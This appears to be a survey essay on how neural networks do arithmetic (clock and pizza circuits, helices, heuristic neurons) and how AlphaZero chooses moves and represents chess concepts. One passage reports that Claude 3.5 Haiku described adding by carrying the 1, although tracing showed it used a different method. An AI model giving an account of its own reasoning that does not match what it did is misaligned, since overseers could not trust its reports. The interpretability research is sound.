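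A pizza network takes the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. On the ordinary clock, 10 and 3 add up to 1, and their midpoint is in the direction of 15°. The midpoint of 5 and 8, which also add up to 1, is in the opposite direction, at 195°. All the pairs that add up to 1 have their midpoints on this line through the centre, and pairs with a different total have theirs on a different line. The network has to find which line the midpoint is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it falls into. It does this by doubling the direction, since twice 15° is 30°, the position of 1 on the clock, and twice 195° is 390°, which is the same position. The network can use absolute values to do the doubling, without multiplying the inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, and units that replace negative totals with zero can easily produce absolute values.

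This method has a weakness that rotation lacks. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other on the clock, and so are 2 and 8. Both midpoints are at the centre, although the answers are 8 and 10. Even when two numbers are only nearly opposite, the midpoint is close to the centre and the evidence is weak. In the formula, this appears as an extra factor:

score for c = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

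The right answer scores 0.71 for 5 and 8, but 0.26 for 10 and 3. The clock method would give it a score of 1 both times.

Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the methods apart. In a network with fixed attention, the score of the right answer depended strongly on how far apart the inputs were. When the researchers isolated a single circle, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in scores, against 75% for the clock formula. The network got 32.8% of sums right with only one circle left, 91.4% with three and 100% with six. Accuracy rose because numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on all the others. A network with ordinary attention got 100% with three circles.

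### Revisions since 2024

How the middle layer doubled an angle remained unclear, because Zhong and colleagues had only checked that it did so for every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, showed that it works like a student estimating the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles. Each unit contributes one rectangle, and the exact area would be

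∫ max(0, cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)),

with φ running once round the circle. The right-hand side is the score that the network needs. From this description they could calculate a limit on the layer's error without running the network on every pair.

Two later papers dispute that clock and pizza are really different. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of one strategy, which resembles a classical result called the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, several numbers below 91 leave remainder 3 when divided by 7, and several leave remainder 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both. The frequencies in a network work similarly, except that each one favours a group of answers instead of fixing an exact remainder. In the clock example,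 frequency 1 favours 12, 1 and 2, while frequency 5 favours 6, 8 and 1, so only 1 is in both groups. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and networks trained with many different moduli matched this prediction. A network can work with one frequency, but the right answer then scores so little above the others that training rarely produces such a solution.

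In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues compared hundreds of trained networks and found that those with ordinary attention and those with fixed attention were almost indistinguishable. In both, the units after the attention layer receive something very close to the sum of the two points, as in the pizza method. The same was true of the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. They conclude that the pure clock method is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

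If they are right, part of the original account needs correcting. Nanda and colleagues thought that attention did much of the multiplying, but on the newer account it is mostly the units after attention that combine the angles. The rest of the account is unaffected. All these researchers agree that the network places numbers on circles and adds up waves that peak together at the right answer, and the deletion experiments tested that directly.

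He and colleagues connect this procedure to the weak clues described earlier. They studied a network with 512 units that adds modulo 23, and showed that each unit gives a biased and noisy signal about the answer. The units are spread evenly round each circle, and this symmetry makes most of their errors cancel. In an idealised version of the network, only two false peaks remain, at double each input. For 10 + 15, the right answer, 2, gets the highest score, while 20 and 7 each get a little under half as much. So the network does add up weak clues, but the symmetry makes the result reliable for every pair of inputs.

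The reason training finds waves is less settled. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training won't necessarily find a solution just because it is available, and traces the waves to statistics of the training examples.

### Unfamiliar but exact

The network's answers are correct, as anyone can confirm by checking all 12,769 pairs. It reaches them by a fixed sequence of operations that works for every pair, including those it never saw in training. The trigonometric identities guarantee that the right answer gets the highest score. This isn't deduction in the sense of applying explicit rules to symbols, because the network contains no stated rule of arithmetic.

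To add 87 and 50 modulo 113, most people would work out 137 digit by digit and subtract 113. Nobody would place both numbers on five circles and score all 113 possible answers, as the network does. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because the network never had digits to work with. A person who had to learn the sums of 113 meaningless symbols from examples could not use column addition either. People also turn a clock hand to work out when a meeting ends, but using several clocks at once and adding up the scores is strange.

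The procedure is unfamiliar, but it is precise and people can understand it. It can be written in a few lines of mathematics, and a mathematician would recognise every line. This case counts against the argument that a network's method must be inexact because people don't use it.

A procedure can also look complicated until someone finds the right way to describe it. When researchers trained transformers to multiply modulo a prime number, the networks seemed to use every frequency, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) analyses such a network with waves suited to multiplication instead. The analysis replaces each number with an exponent, which turns multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5.

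One small network shows that training on examples can produce an exact procedure, but it doesn't show how often large networks learn one. Modular addition has a short mathematical solution made of waves, while nobody knows whether recognising a good chess move has any short solution. The researchers could test every possible input, which is impossible for a language model. Nanda and colleagues note that their analysis took a great deal of manual work on a network with a single task, and that larger models combine many more mechanisms. Language models also place numbers on circles, but they learned arithmetic along with everything else.

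Networks that arrange numbers in neat circles may not be typical, even among small networks. Of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to perfect accuracy, only 34% had embeddings that met their strict test for circles, as did about 10% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. McCracken and colleagues later fitted waves successfully to many deeper networks, so some of these may be less unusual than they looked. Still, researchers can evidently be unsure how a network adds even when it makes no mistakes.

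## How language models add numbers

Several research groups have also studied what happens inside a language model when it must give a sum immediately after the equals sign, without writing out steps. Most of the models they examined are small or old by 2026 standards: GPT-J (2021), Pythia-6.9B (2023), versions of Llama 3 (2024) and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku (October 2024). Llama 3 reads every whole number up to 999 as a single symbol, so, like the network that learned clock arithmetic, it never receives 36 as a 3 followed by a 6.

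### Many small rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the components that do arithmetic in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used activation patching, which involves copying a component's activations from one prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", into the model's run on another, such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama3-8B, a handful of attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where artificial neurons in the second half of the network compute the answer. When the researchers replaced the activations of all other components with averages, the model kept 96% of its performance across the four basic operations. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the neurons in each layer, were enough to get the answers right.

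The researchers then plotted how active each of these neurons was for every pair of numbers. Many plots showed a simple pattern. One neuron is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180. Others respond when a number is even, when the two numbers are equal, or when a number has a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such pattern.

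Many of these neurons raise the scores of answers that fit their pattern. Suppose that, for 226 − 68, one neuron raises the scores of answers from 150 to 180, another those from 140 to 160, and a third those ending in 8. Only 158 fits all three patterns. Neurons that respond to just one of the two numbers often pass information to later neurons instead. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics" because each neuron contributes a rule of thumb and no fixed sequence of steps connects them.

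Two ablation experiments support this. In the first, the researchers switched off all the neurons that shared a pattern. Accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern fell by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%, and it fell less on other problems. In the second, they switched off neurons whose patterns fitted a particular problem. This lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons whose patterns did not fit. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 fitting neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The researchers could therefore predict from the labels alone which neurons the model would use for a problem, which is better evidence than the plots by themselves.

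On average, more neurons fit the problems that Llama3-8B got wrong than the ones it got right, but together these neurons pushed slightly less strongly toward the right answer. A lack of rules therefore does not explain the model's mistakes. In Pythia-6.9B the rules built up gradually over training, as rotation did in the clock-arithmetic network. But they were already the main source of right answers at the earliest stage the researchers examined, whereas the clock-arithmetic network at first relied on memorised sums.

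### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%.

Instead of starting with single neurons, the researchers looked at how a model's whole list of activations changes from one number to the next. A straight line and four circles described the changes well. The numbers go round the circles once every 2, 5, 10 and 100, so the model represents a number a roughly by

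a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

A circle stretched along a line makes a helix, the shape of a spring. A number's position on each circle reflects a familiar property. Its position on the circle of 10, for instance, gives its last digit, and its position on the circle of 2 shows whether it is odd or even.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotation, using the clock method described earlier. The angles for 36 + 59 are as follows.

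| Circle | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 or 195 |

The straight line can separate 95 from 195, and the smaller circles rule out near misses such as 94 and 96.

Representing numbers only as positions along a line would be simpler, but the positions would have to be extremely precise. The researchers fitted a line that accounted for 99.7% of the variation they were modelling in GPT-J's activations. When they used positions along this line to add numbers, they got fewer than 20% of the sums up to 100 right, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% right.

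To check that GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers ran it on a sum with one number changed and inserted the helix's version of the original number. The score of the original answer rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations and 3.09 for a polynomial curve. Deleting the helix from the activations did about as much damage as deleting all the activations.

The evidence for the rotation is weaker. In GPT-J, layers 14 to 18 turn the helices for the two numbers into a helix for their sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn that into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the multiplication of sines and cosines that rotation requires. The sum's helix also mattered less in Llama3.1-8B, the best of the three models at addition, and they think this model likely uses modified methods.

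When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was usually exactly ten too small (45.7%) or ten too large (27.9%). These errors are better explained by how GPT-J scores possible answers than by a failure to carry. The scores peak every ten numbers, so 85 and 105 score closest to a correct answer of 95. A schoolchild who forgets to carry also ends up ten short, but only on sums where the last digits add up to ten or more, and GPT-J's errors of minus ten were no more common on those sums than its other errors were.

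### Two paths to 95

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Single neurons in large models often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers built a stand-in for part of the network from 30 million "features", which are each active on few inputs and are often easier to interpret than neurons. They then traced which features influenced which others as the model reached its answer.

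One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for adding a number near 57 lead to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and that feature leads to one for a sum near 92.

The other path works out the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature that acts like an entry in an addition table, recording that 6 plus 9 ends in 5.

Together, the two results determine the answer, because 95 is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Nothing has to be carried, since the estimate already includes the ten from 6 + 9 = 15. Any estimate between 90 and 100 would lead to the same answer. An estimate of 88 would lead to 85, which is off by exactly ten, the kind of error GPT-J makes most often.

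Anthropic's researchers tested the paths by suppressing features. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit was unchanged, and the last digit was 8, as in 9 + 9 = 18. By the same pattern, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given an answer ending in 2, as in 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. The results therefore confirm that the paths are separate more clearly than they confirm how either one works.

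The feature for 6 plus 9 also works outside written sums. In one list of references, the model had to predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. Volume 1 came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. The 6 plus 9 feature was active here too, and when Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This result would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised the string "36+59=95". The model had therefore learned a piece of addition that it could reuse.

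When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method people are taught, saying that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. They traced the answer in that conversation and found the same features as before. The reply was partly right about the last digits, but it left out the estimate and included a carried 1 that the researchers had not found in their tracing. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and that training separately shaped how it adds. The model's explanation is poor evidence of how it adds.

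This finding comes from one sum in one model. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their published cases from those successes.

### One mechanism or three?

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides research on the subject into studies that find algorithms and studies that find heuristics. Much of the disagreement disappears when each side's results are described in the other's terms. A neuron that responds when a sum ends in 5 is responding to one position on the circle of 10, and one that responds to sums between 150 and 180 is responding to a stretch of the line, or to an arc of a large circle. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the broad patterns to estimate the sum and the patterns that repeat every ten to find its last digit. According to *Close enough?* (2026), a 2024 study had already found a similar split,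 in which some layers use slow waves to approximate the size of the answer and others use fast waves to handle remainders.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that fall into separate clusters, each of which computes the sum for one circle. At least in this case, neurons that look like a loose set of rules when examined one at a time are part of an organised calculation.

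The model uses the same 28 neurons for questions such as which month is six months after August. It computes 6 + 8 = 14 and converts 14 to February, although it arranges the months in a circle of twelve and could have gone round that circle instead. When Feucht and colleagues copied activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied in the other direction, it tended to answer 14. Even for questions about months that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, copying showed that it had computed the right sum (here 30) in 63% of cases, so it often went wrong in converting the sum back into a month.

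Researchers still disagree about whether the whole process counts as an algorithm. In the clock-arithmetic network, trigonometry guarantees that the right answer scores highest. Nobody has shown this for a language model, and GPT-J gets about a fifth of two-digit sums wrong. Feucht and colleagues also had to push the activations along the circles with ten times their normal strength to change the answers reliably, which suggests that other parts of the model contribute. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, some important features, such as one for answers beginning with 9, don't correspond to waves. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) notes that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in one model, and this best fits the evidence on addition. Models seem to do much of the addition by calculating on circles, while also using cruder rules.

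### The same sum in symbols, words and code

A model may solve a problem written in symbols but fail when the same problem appears in a story. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (July 2026), Naganna, Sijan and Kalita tested whether this happens because the model uses different neurons. They gave three Llama-3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. The format mattered a lot for multiplication, where Llama-3-8B got 75.4% right in symbols, 65.3% in words and 96.9% in code.

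The researchers listed the most important neurons for each format and kept those that appeared on all three lists. Keeping only these shared neurons active in the later layers preserved nearly all of the model's performance at addition and subtraction. Switching them off did far more damage than switching off the same number of neurons chosen at random.

Next, the researchers took problems that a model had solved in one format and failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This repaired over 97% of failed additions and subtractions, and 80–85% of failed multiplications. Copying the activations of randomly chosen neurons repaired almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that most failures come from the wrong activity in the shared neurons. However, a probe can already read the answer from these layers, so the copied activations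 may have supplied the right number. The repairs are therefore good evidence that the last stage of the calculation is shared, but weaker evidence of where the failed runs went wrong.

It is also less certain that each neuron does the same job in all three formats. For addition, only 53.9% of the shared neurons received exactly the same set of labels in each format, and for the other operations the figure was between 20% and 25%. Requiring an exact match is strict because one neuron can have several labels. The sets of labels still overlapped much more than chance would predict.

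### Longer sums and newer models

The answers to the sums so far are short enough to be a single symbol. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies longer sums, in which a more recent small model, Qwen3-4B, adds three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer one digit at a time from the left, so it has to work out the carry into each column before it has written any digits to the right.

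In 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds column adds up to 5, the tens to 14 and the units to 11. The tens and units together contribute 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51 to the hundreds column. Rounding this down gives a carry of 1, so the first digit is 6. Wen and colleagues found that the model's activations vary smoothly with this amount, as if it had estimated 1.51 and then rounded down. If the true amount is 1.98, a small error can push the estimate past 2 and make the digit one too high. The model's mistakes do tend to be off by one, and they cluster where the amount is close to a whole number. Most of this evidence comes from probes and maps of the activations, so it supports the theory that the model estimates and rounds, but doesn't show step by step how it does the rounding.

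Other networks learn other methods, depending on how they receive their numbers. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small model that learned to represent the carry explicitly when its training problems were suitably formatted. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that networks trained only on addition reliably develop circles when they have to produce the answer in several pieces, but only some do when the whole answer is one symbol.

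None of these studies examined the inner workings of a leading 2026 model, so they don't show how the strongest models now add. Newer models may well have circles too, since circles have been found in many separately trained language models.

### What is left of the difference from people

People don't always add the way they were taught either. Lindsey and colleagues point out that many people know by heart that 6 + 9 = 15. People can also estimate that 36 + 59 is a bit over 90. Someone who reasons "it's in the nineties and ends in 5, so it's 95" is using both of Claude 3.5 Haiku's paths. At that level of detail, the model adds as a person might, though it doesn't use column addition.

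The model combines the steps differently from a person. A person would probably estimate the sum and check the last digit one after the other, and could say which came first. The model does both at once and combines them by adding up scores for many possible answers. A person who adds in columns carries a whole number, while Qwen3-4B seems to use a quantity that can be almost enough to carry. This leads to different mistakes. Forgetting to carry causes errors only in sums that need a carry, but GPT-J is also off by ten on sums that don't.

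Some of the contrast with people may come from how models receive numbers. Nikankin and colleagues note that the methods people use depend on splitting numbers into digits, and that models which process one digit at a time might work differently. But *Close enough?* also describes evidence of separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds in models that process a three-digit number as one symbol. Those models had apparently learned to split numbers into digits from the way people write about numbers.

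## AlphaZero: how it chooses moves and which human ideas it holds

AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go without seeing any human games, whereas language models learned arithmetic from text that people wrote. If AlphaZero's network contains human chess ideas, it can't have copied them from people.

### Learning from the rules

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a tree search. For chess, the network's input is a stack of 8-by-8 grids that mark where each kind of piece stands now and stood a few moves ago, plus facts such as whether castling is still allowed. The network outputs a probability for each move, called the policy, and an estimate of the game's result, called the value, which ranges from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win).

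The weights start out random, so the first games are random too. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how the program then improves. It plays both sides and runs 800 simulated lines of play before each move. When the game ends, every position in it has two labels: the share of simulations that went to each move, and the final result. Training shifts the policy output towards those shares and the value output towards the result. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, the error for one position is

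(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where z is the result, v is the value output, π is a move's share of the simulations and p is its probability in the policy output. For example, if the network gave a move a probability of 10% but the search spent 40% of its simulations on it, training pushes the 10% upwards. The next search then starts from a better guess. In chess this took nine hours and 44 million games, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that one trained on chess cannot play Go well.

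### How the search chooses a move

Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the search adds the result to the running average of every move on the path. At each step along the way, the program follows the move with the highest score. *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (2025) gives a simple form of the formula:

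score = Q + C × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value found so far after that move, P is the move's probability in the policy output, n is how many simulations have tried it, and N is how many have passed through the position. The second part of the formula is a bonus for moves that have a high probability in the policy output but that few simulations have tried. C sets the size of the bonus. In AlphaZero, C grows slowly as the search goes on, according to *Chess AI* (2021).

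Suppose a position has three possible moves, 100 simulations have passed through it (so √N is 10), and C is 1.

| Move | Q | P | n | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a pawn | 0.20 | 0.6 | 79 | 0.075 | 0.275 |
| Move a rook | 0.10 | 0.3 | 19 | 0.150 | 0.250 |
| Sacrifice a knight | −0.05 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.333 | 0.283 |

The next simulation follows the sacrifice, even though its average is the worst, because the search has rarely visited it. If the new position gets a value of −0.35, the sacrifice's average falls to −0.15 and its score to 0.10, and the search returns to the pawn move. If the new position gets 0.80, the average rises to 0.23 and the score to 0.48, and the search follows the sacrifice again. When the search ends, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits. Discussing AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo, Halina explains that a few freak results distort visit counts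 less than they distort averages.

Chess allows some deduction: if every reply to a move leads to checkmate, the move must win. Traditional chess programs use a procedure of the same form, called minimax, which assumes that each side will choose its best move and carries the value at the end of the best line back to the start. But the search usually stops long before checkmate, so this value is normally an estimate. AlphaZero instead averages all the estimates from the lines that follow a move. Silver and colleagues suggest that this works well with a neural network because the network's errors tend to cancel in an average, while minimax tends to carry the largest errors back to the start. AlphaZero follows the rules of chess exactly when it generates positions and recognises checkmate, but it chooses its moves by combining estimates.

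### The match with Stockfish

The best-known test of AlphaZero was a match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, the computer chess champion of 2016. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2018) reports that AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest. It searched about 60,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. It also won a match with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. These figures show that AlphaZero searched more selectively. They don't show that it used less computation, because the two programs ran on different hardware and a large network takes far more work to evaluate a position than Stockfish's hand-written formula did.

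Silver and colleagues call this selective search "arguably a more humanlike approach". It is more humanlike than Stockfish's search, but AlphaZero still examines nearly 11 million positions in three minutes.

AlphaZero's style surprised strong players. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who analysed thousands of its games with Women's International Master Natasha Regan, says in DeepMind's own account, *AlphaZero*, that the program keeps its own pieces active and restricts its opponent's. It also seems to give less weight than usual to material, the total worth of the pieces on the board, and gives up pieces early for advantages that appear only much later.

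Players also noticed how readily AlphaZero pushed the pawn in front of its king's rook. Silver and colleagues published ten games in 2017, and AlphaZero advanced this pawn at least two squares in all eight that it played as White. In one, the pawn reached the sixth rank on move 42, close to Black's king. Three moves later Stockfish's queen retreated into the corner behind the pawn, where it stayed until Stockfish gave it up for a rook on move 56. AlphaZero had given up a rook for a knight along the way. The researchers chose which games to publish, so these are not a fair sample, but they illustrate what players noticed.

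However, much of this was unusual for a computer rather than for a person. Sadler compared the games to the secret notebooks of a great player from the past, and saw in them a "very human sense of consistent purpose". He thought older programs drifted when there was nothing concrete to calculate. The most famous surprise for human experts came in Go, in the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Go players traditionally place stones on the third line from the edge to take territory and on the fourth to gain influence, but AlphaGo's move 37 was on the fifth. Lee said he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, but after seeing this move he concluded, "Surely AlphaGo is creative." Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaGo had first learned to predict the moves of human experts, yet it still found a move that people would have rejected.

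### How people choose moves

In the 1930s and 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud as they chose a move. Grandmasters did not look much further ahead than strong amateurs, but they considered better moves from the start. They could also rebuild a position from a real game after seeing it for a few seconds. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon found that masters lost most of their advantage over weaker players at this task when the pieces were placed at random. Chase and Simon concluded that masters recognise familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks.

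*Searching for answers* (2023) notes that it is still disputed whether expertise comes mainly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) studied the question in a simpler game, where players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. Its model scores a position by counting patterns such as three in a row, explores a tree of likely continuations, and sometimes overlooks a pattern. The model predicted about 41% of people's moves, far more than chance, and the squares it explored tended to be the ones people looked at.

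The researchers then fitted the model to 30 people over five sessions of practice. The players gained an average of 90 points in Elo, the rating system used in chess. In the model, planning further ahead accounted for 36 of these points and overlooking less accounted for 46. The players did not get better at scoring patterns. Among 1,000 users of a mobile app, who started out with worse judgement, all three skills improved.

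The study does not refute Chase and Simon, because its players were not grandmasters and a new game has no patterns built up over centuries for them to learn. Its estimate that people plan four to six moves ahead is also higher than what players report, and its model chooses the later moves in a plan only loosely. Beginners may do something simpler still, as *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* suggests.

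Strong human players also rely mostly on judgement rather than deduction. A player who works out a forced checkmate is deducing, but most lines of thought stop at a position that the player judges by experience. At this level of detail, people and AlphaZero both pick out a few promising moves, work through what could follow and evaluate the resulting positions. AlphaZero does this for vastly more positions. It may also combine its evaluations differently. AlphaZero averages them, while van Opheusden and colleagues assume in their model that people expect the opponent's best reply, as in minimax, though nobody has observed this directly.

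### Does searching by simulation count as insight?

Halina asks whether AlphaGo solves problems creatively by the standards psychologists apply to animals. For example, some ravens get food hanging from a long string on their first attempt by pulling up a length of string, stepping on it and pulling again. Researchers who credit the ravens with insight think the birds tried out the sequence in their minds. These researchers also look for general knowledge about objects that the animal can use in new situations.

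Halina argues that AlphaGo meets the first standard. Its search tests possible moves before the program plays one, and can find good moves that the program never played in training. The search also explores some moves that the policy output rates poorly, so the program doesn't only repeat what worked before.

AlphaGo fails the second standard. People who know Go can quickly adapt to Tibetan Go, which gives extra points for holding all four corners, but AlphaGo could not play such variants. Halina therefore concludes that AlphaGo has one important part of animal insight and lacks another. AlphaZero has the same limitation, because its learning method, though general, has to produce a new network for each game.

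Psychologists define insight as finding a solution without trial and error, so a critic could object that these programs lack it because they try thousands of lines. Halina would presumably answer that the trials are imagined, as the raven's are. That is a good reason to call the search planning, but it doesn't show that the programs and the raven use the same procedure, since the raven probably doesn't average thousands of imagined outcomes.

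### Human ideas in the network

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts in the network with the help of Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion. They defined each concept as something a program can calculate from a position. Some were simple, such as whether a player still has both bishops. Others came from Stockfish's evaluation formula, such as mobility (how freely the pieces can move) and king safety. They ran the network on positions from human games and trained probes to read each concept from each of its 20 main layers, at many points during AlphaZero's training. For comparison, they trained probes on the bare board and on random numbers.

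Probes could predict many of the concepts more accurately from the network than from the board. From 64,000 training steps onwards, a probe on the tenth layer accounted for over 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score, which it could hardly predict earlier in training. Probes could also detect whether the opponent threatens checkmate, which suggests that the network itself looks at least one move ahead. They could not predict a few concepts, mostly about pawns, at any point in training.

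McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's value output from the difference between the two players' counts of each kind of piece. The best-fitting weights settled close to the values beginners learn, such as about five pawns for a rook. Material began to matter after about 16,000 training steps, and king safety and mobility after about 32,000. Kramnik found a similar order by studying games between successive versions, before seeing these measurements. The version from 16,000 steps misjudged exchanges of pieces, and the one from 32,000 underestimated attacks on its king.

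The textbook piece values are averages over many positions from human games, so they are compatible with Sadler's view that AlphaZero put less weight on material. A program's piece values can match the textbook's on average, and the program can still give up a knight when its other pieces are active enough.

In all 12 extreme cases where the probe rated White's position much higher than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's search plays out such captures before it applies its formula, so the formula can ignore them, but AlphaZero's network has to take them into account. The two programs therefore evaluate positions differently partly because they search differently.

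McGrath and colleagues did not alter the concepts inside the network to see whether its moves changed. They acknowledge that some probes may have detected something that only correlates with the human concept.

### Two histories of the opening

AlphaZero discovered all 12 of the openings that people play most often, but its first moves became less varied during training, while human first moves have become more varied over the centuries. McGrath and colleagues compared the two using human games since the fifteenth century. White has 20 possible first moves, and the untrained network gave them roughly equal probability. By the end of training, its choice was about as varied as a choice among seven or eight equally likely moves. Players before 1800 nearly always moved the king's pawn two squares, with about as much variety as a choice among 1.3 equally likely moves. By the end of the twentieth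 century, that figure had risen to 3.7. The early records contain only 135 games, but the trend toward more variety is clear.

The difference between people and AlphaZero probably comes more from their starting points than from how they reason. AlphaZero began with no preference among moves and had to learn that most were worse than the good move people began with and played by tradition.

In the Ruy Lopez opening, players long thought that the Berlin defence was slightly worse than moving the rook's pawn one square. The Berlin became fashionable after Kramnik championed it. AlphaZero came to prefer it soon after mastering the basics, but only in some training runs. Two of the four final networks gave the Berlin a probability of about 90%, and the other two strongly preferred the pawn move. The two replies are about equally good in theory, so training need not lead every network to the same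 one.

### Concepts that fade in later layers

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) argue that chess networks represent human concepts in their early layers but move away from them in deeper layers. They examined a transformer with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level without tree search. Using positions that experts had labelled with six concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away), they trained probes on layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of its 18 layers. In the early layers, the best probes were right about 80–85% of the time. By layer 15, most were right only 50–65% of the time, and guessing would get 50%. They conclude that the deeper layers develop "alien" representations.

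The fading doesn't show that the model's thinking is alien. Two of the three kinds of probe read the activations only at the symbol for the chosen move, so they would miss information the network kept elsewhere. The third read every symbol, yet it did worse than the others even on early layers. It could have matched one of the simpler probes by using only the move symbol, so its low scores must be partly due to the difficulty of training it on so few examples.

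Later layers may also have no further use for a concept. McGrath and colleagues found that some concepts faded in AlphaZero too, including threats and the balance of material. They suggest that the network either uses this information and then discards it, or stores it in a more complicated form that a simple probe cannot read. People also set ideas aside after using them. A player may leave a knight where it is because it has a strong outpost, then think only about which rook to move. The fading of a concept therefore does not by itself show that AlphaZero thinks differently from a person.

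Not every concept fades. The threat of checkmate becomes easier to read all the way through AlphaZero's network, and *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) notes that the bishop pair is clearest in the middle to late layers.

Lomasov and colleagues have better evidence that the model depends on familiar positions. They tested it on Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the back-row pieces. Probes trained on ordinary chess were less accurate there, dropping from 84% to 72% for knight outposts, and the model's play fell closer to amateur level. The probes may themselves have relied on features of ordinary positions, but that can't explain the weaker play. People who rely on memorised openings also lose some of their advantage in Chess960, but a grandmaster wouldn't be expected to drop to amateur level.

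Lomasov and colleagues did not find out what the later layers contain, or alter the early concepts to check whether the choice of move depends on them. Researchers would have to do both, and show that the contents of the later layers don't correspond to anything people use, to show that those layers are alien.

### Do good learners converge?

The opposite expectation is that good learners end up with the same concepts because the task requires them. In chess, a person or program that doesn't know a rook is worth more than a knight will usually lose. A general version of this idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis, holds that different neural networks represent the world more similarly as they improve.

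AlphaZero gives this some support, because it arrived at roughly the textbook piece values and the standard openings without human examples. When McGrath and colleagues repeated the training, the concepts appeared in much the same order and in much the same layers. But the similarity between the runs is weak evidence about learners in general, because both had the same design. The split over the Berlin defence also shows that even runs with the same design diverge where the game allows it.

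Even if a person and a program had the same concepts, they would not necessarily choose moves the same way. Both can take a rook's value into account, for example, but search for moves very differently.

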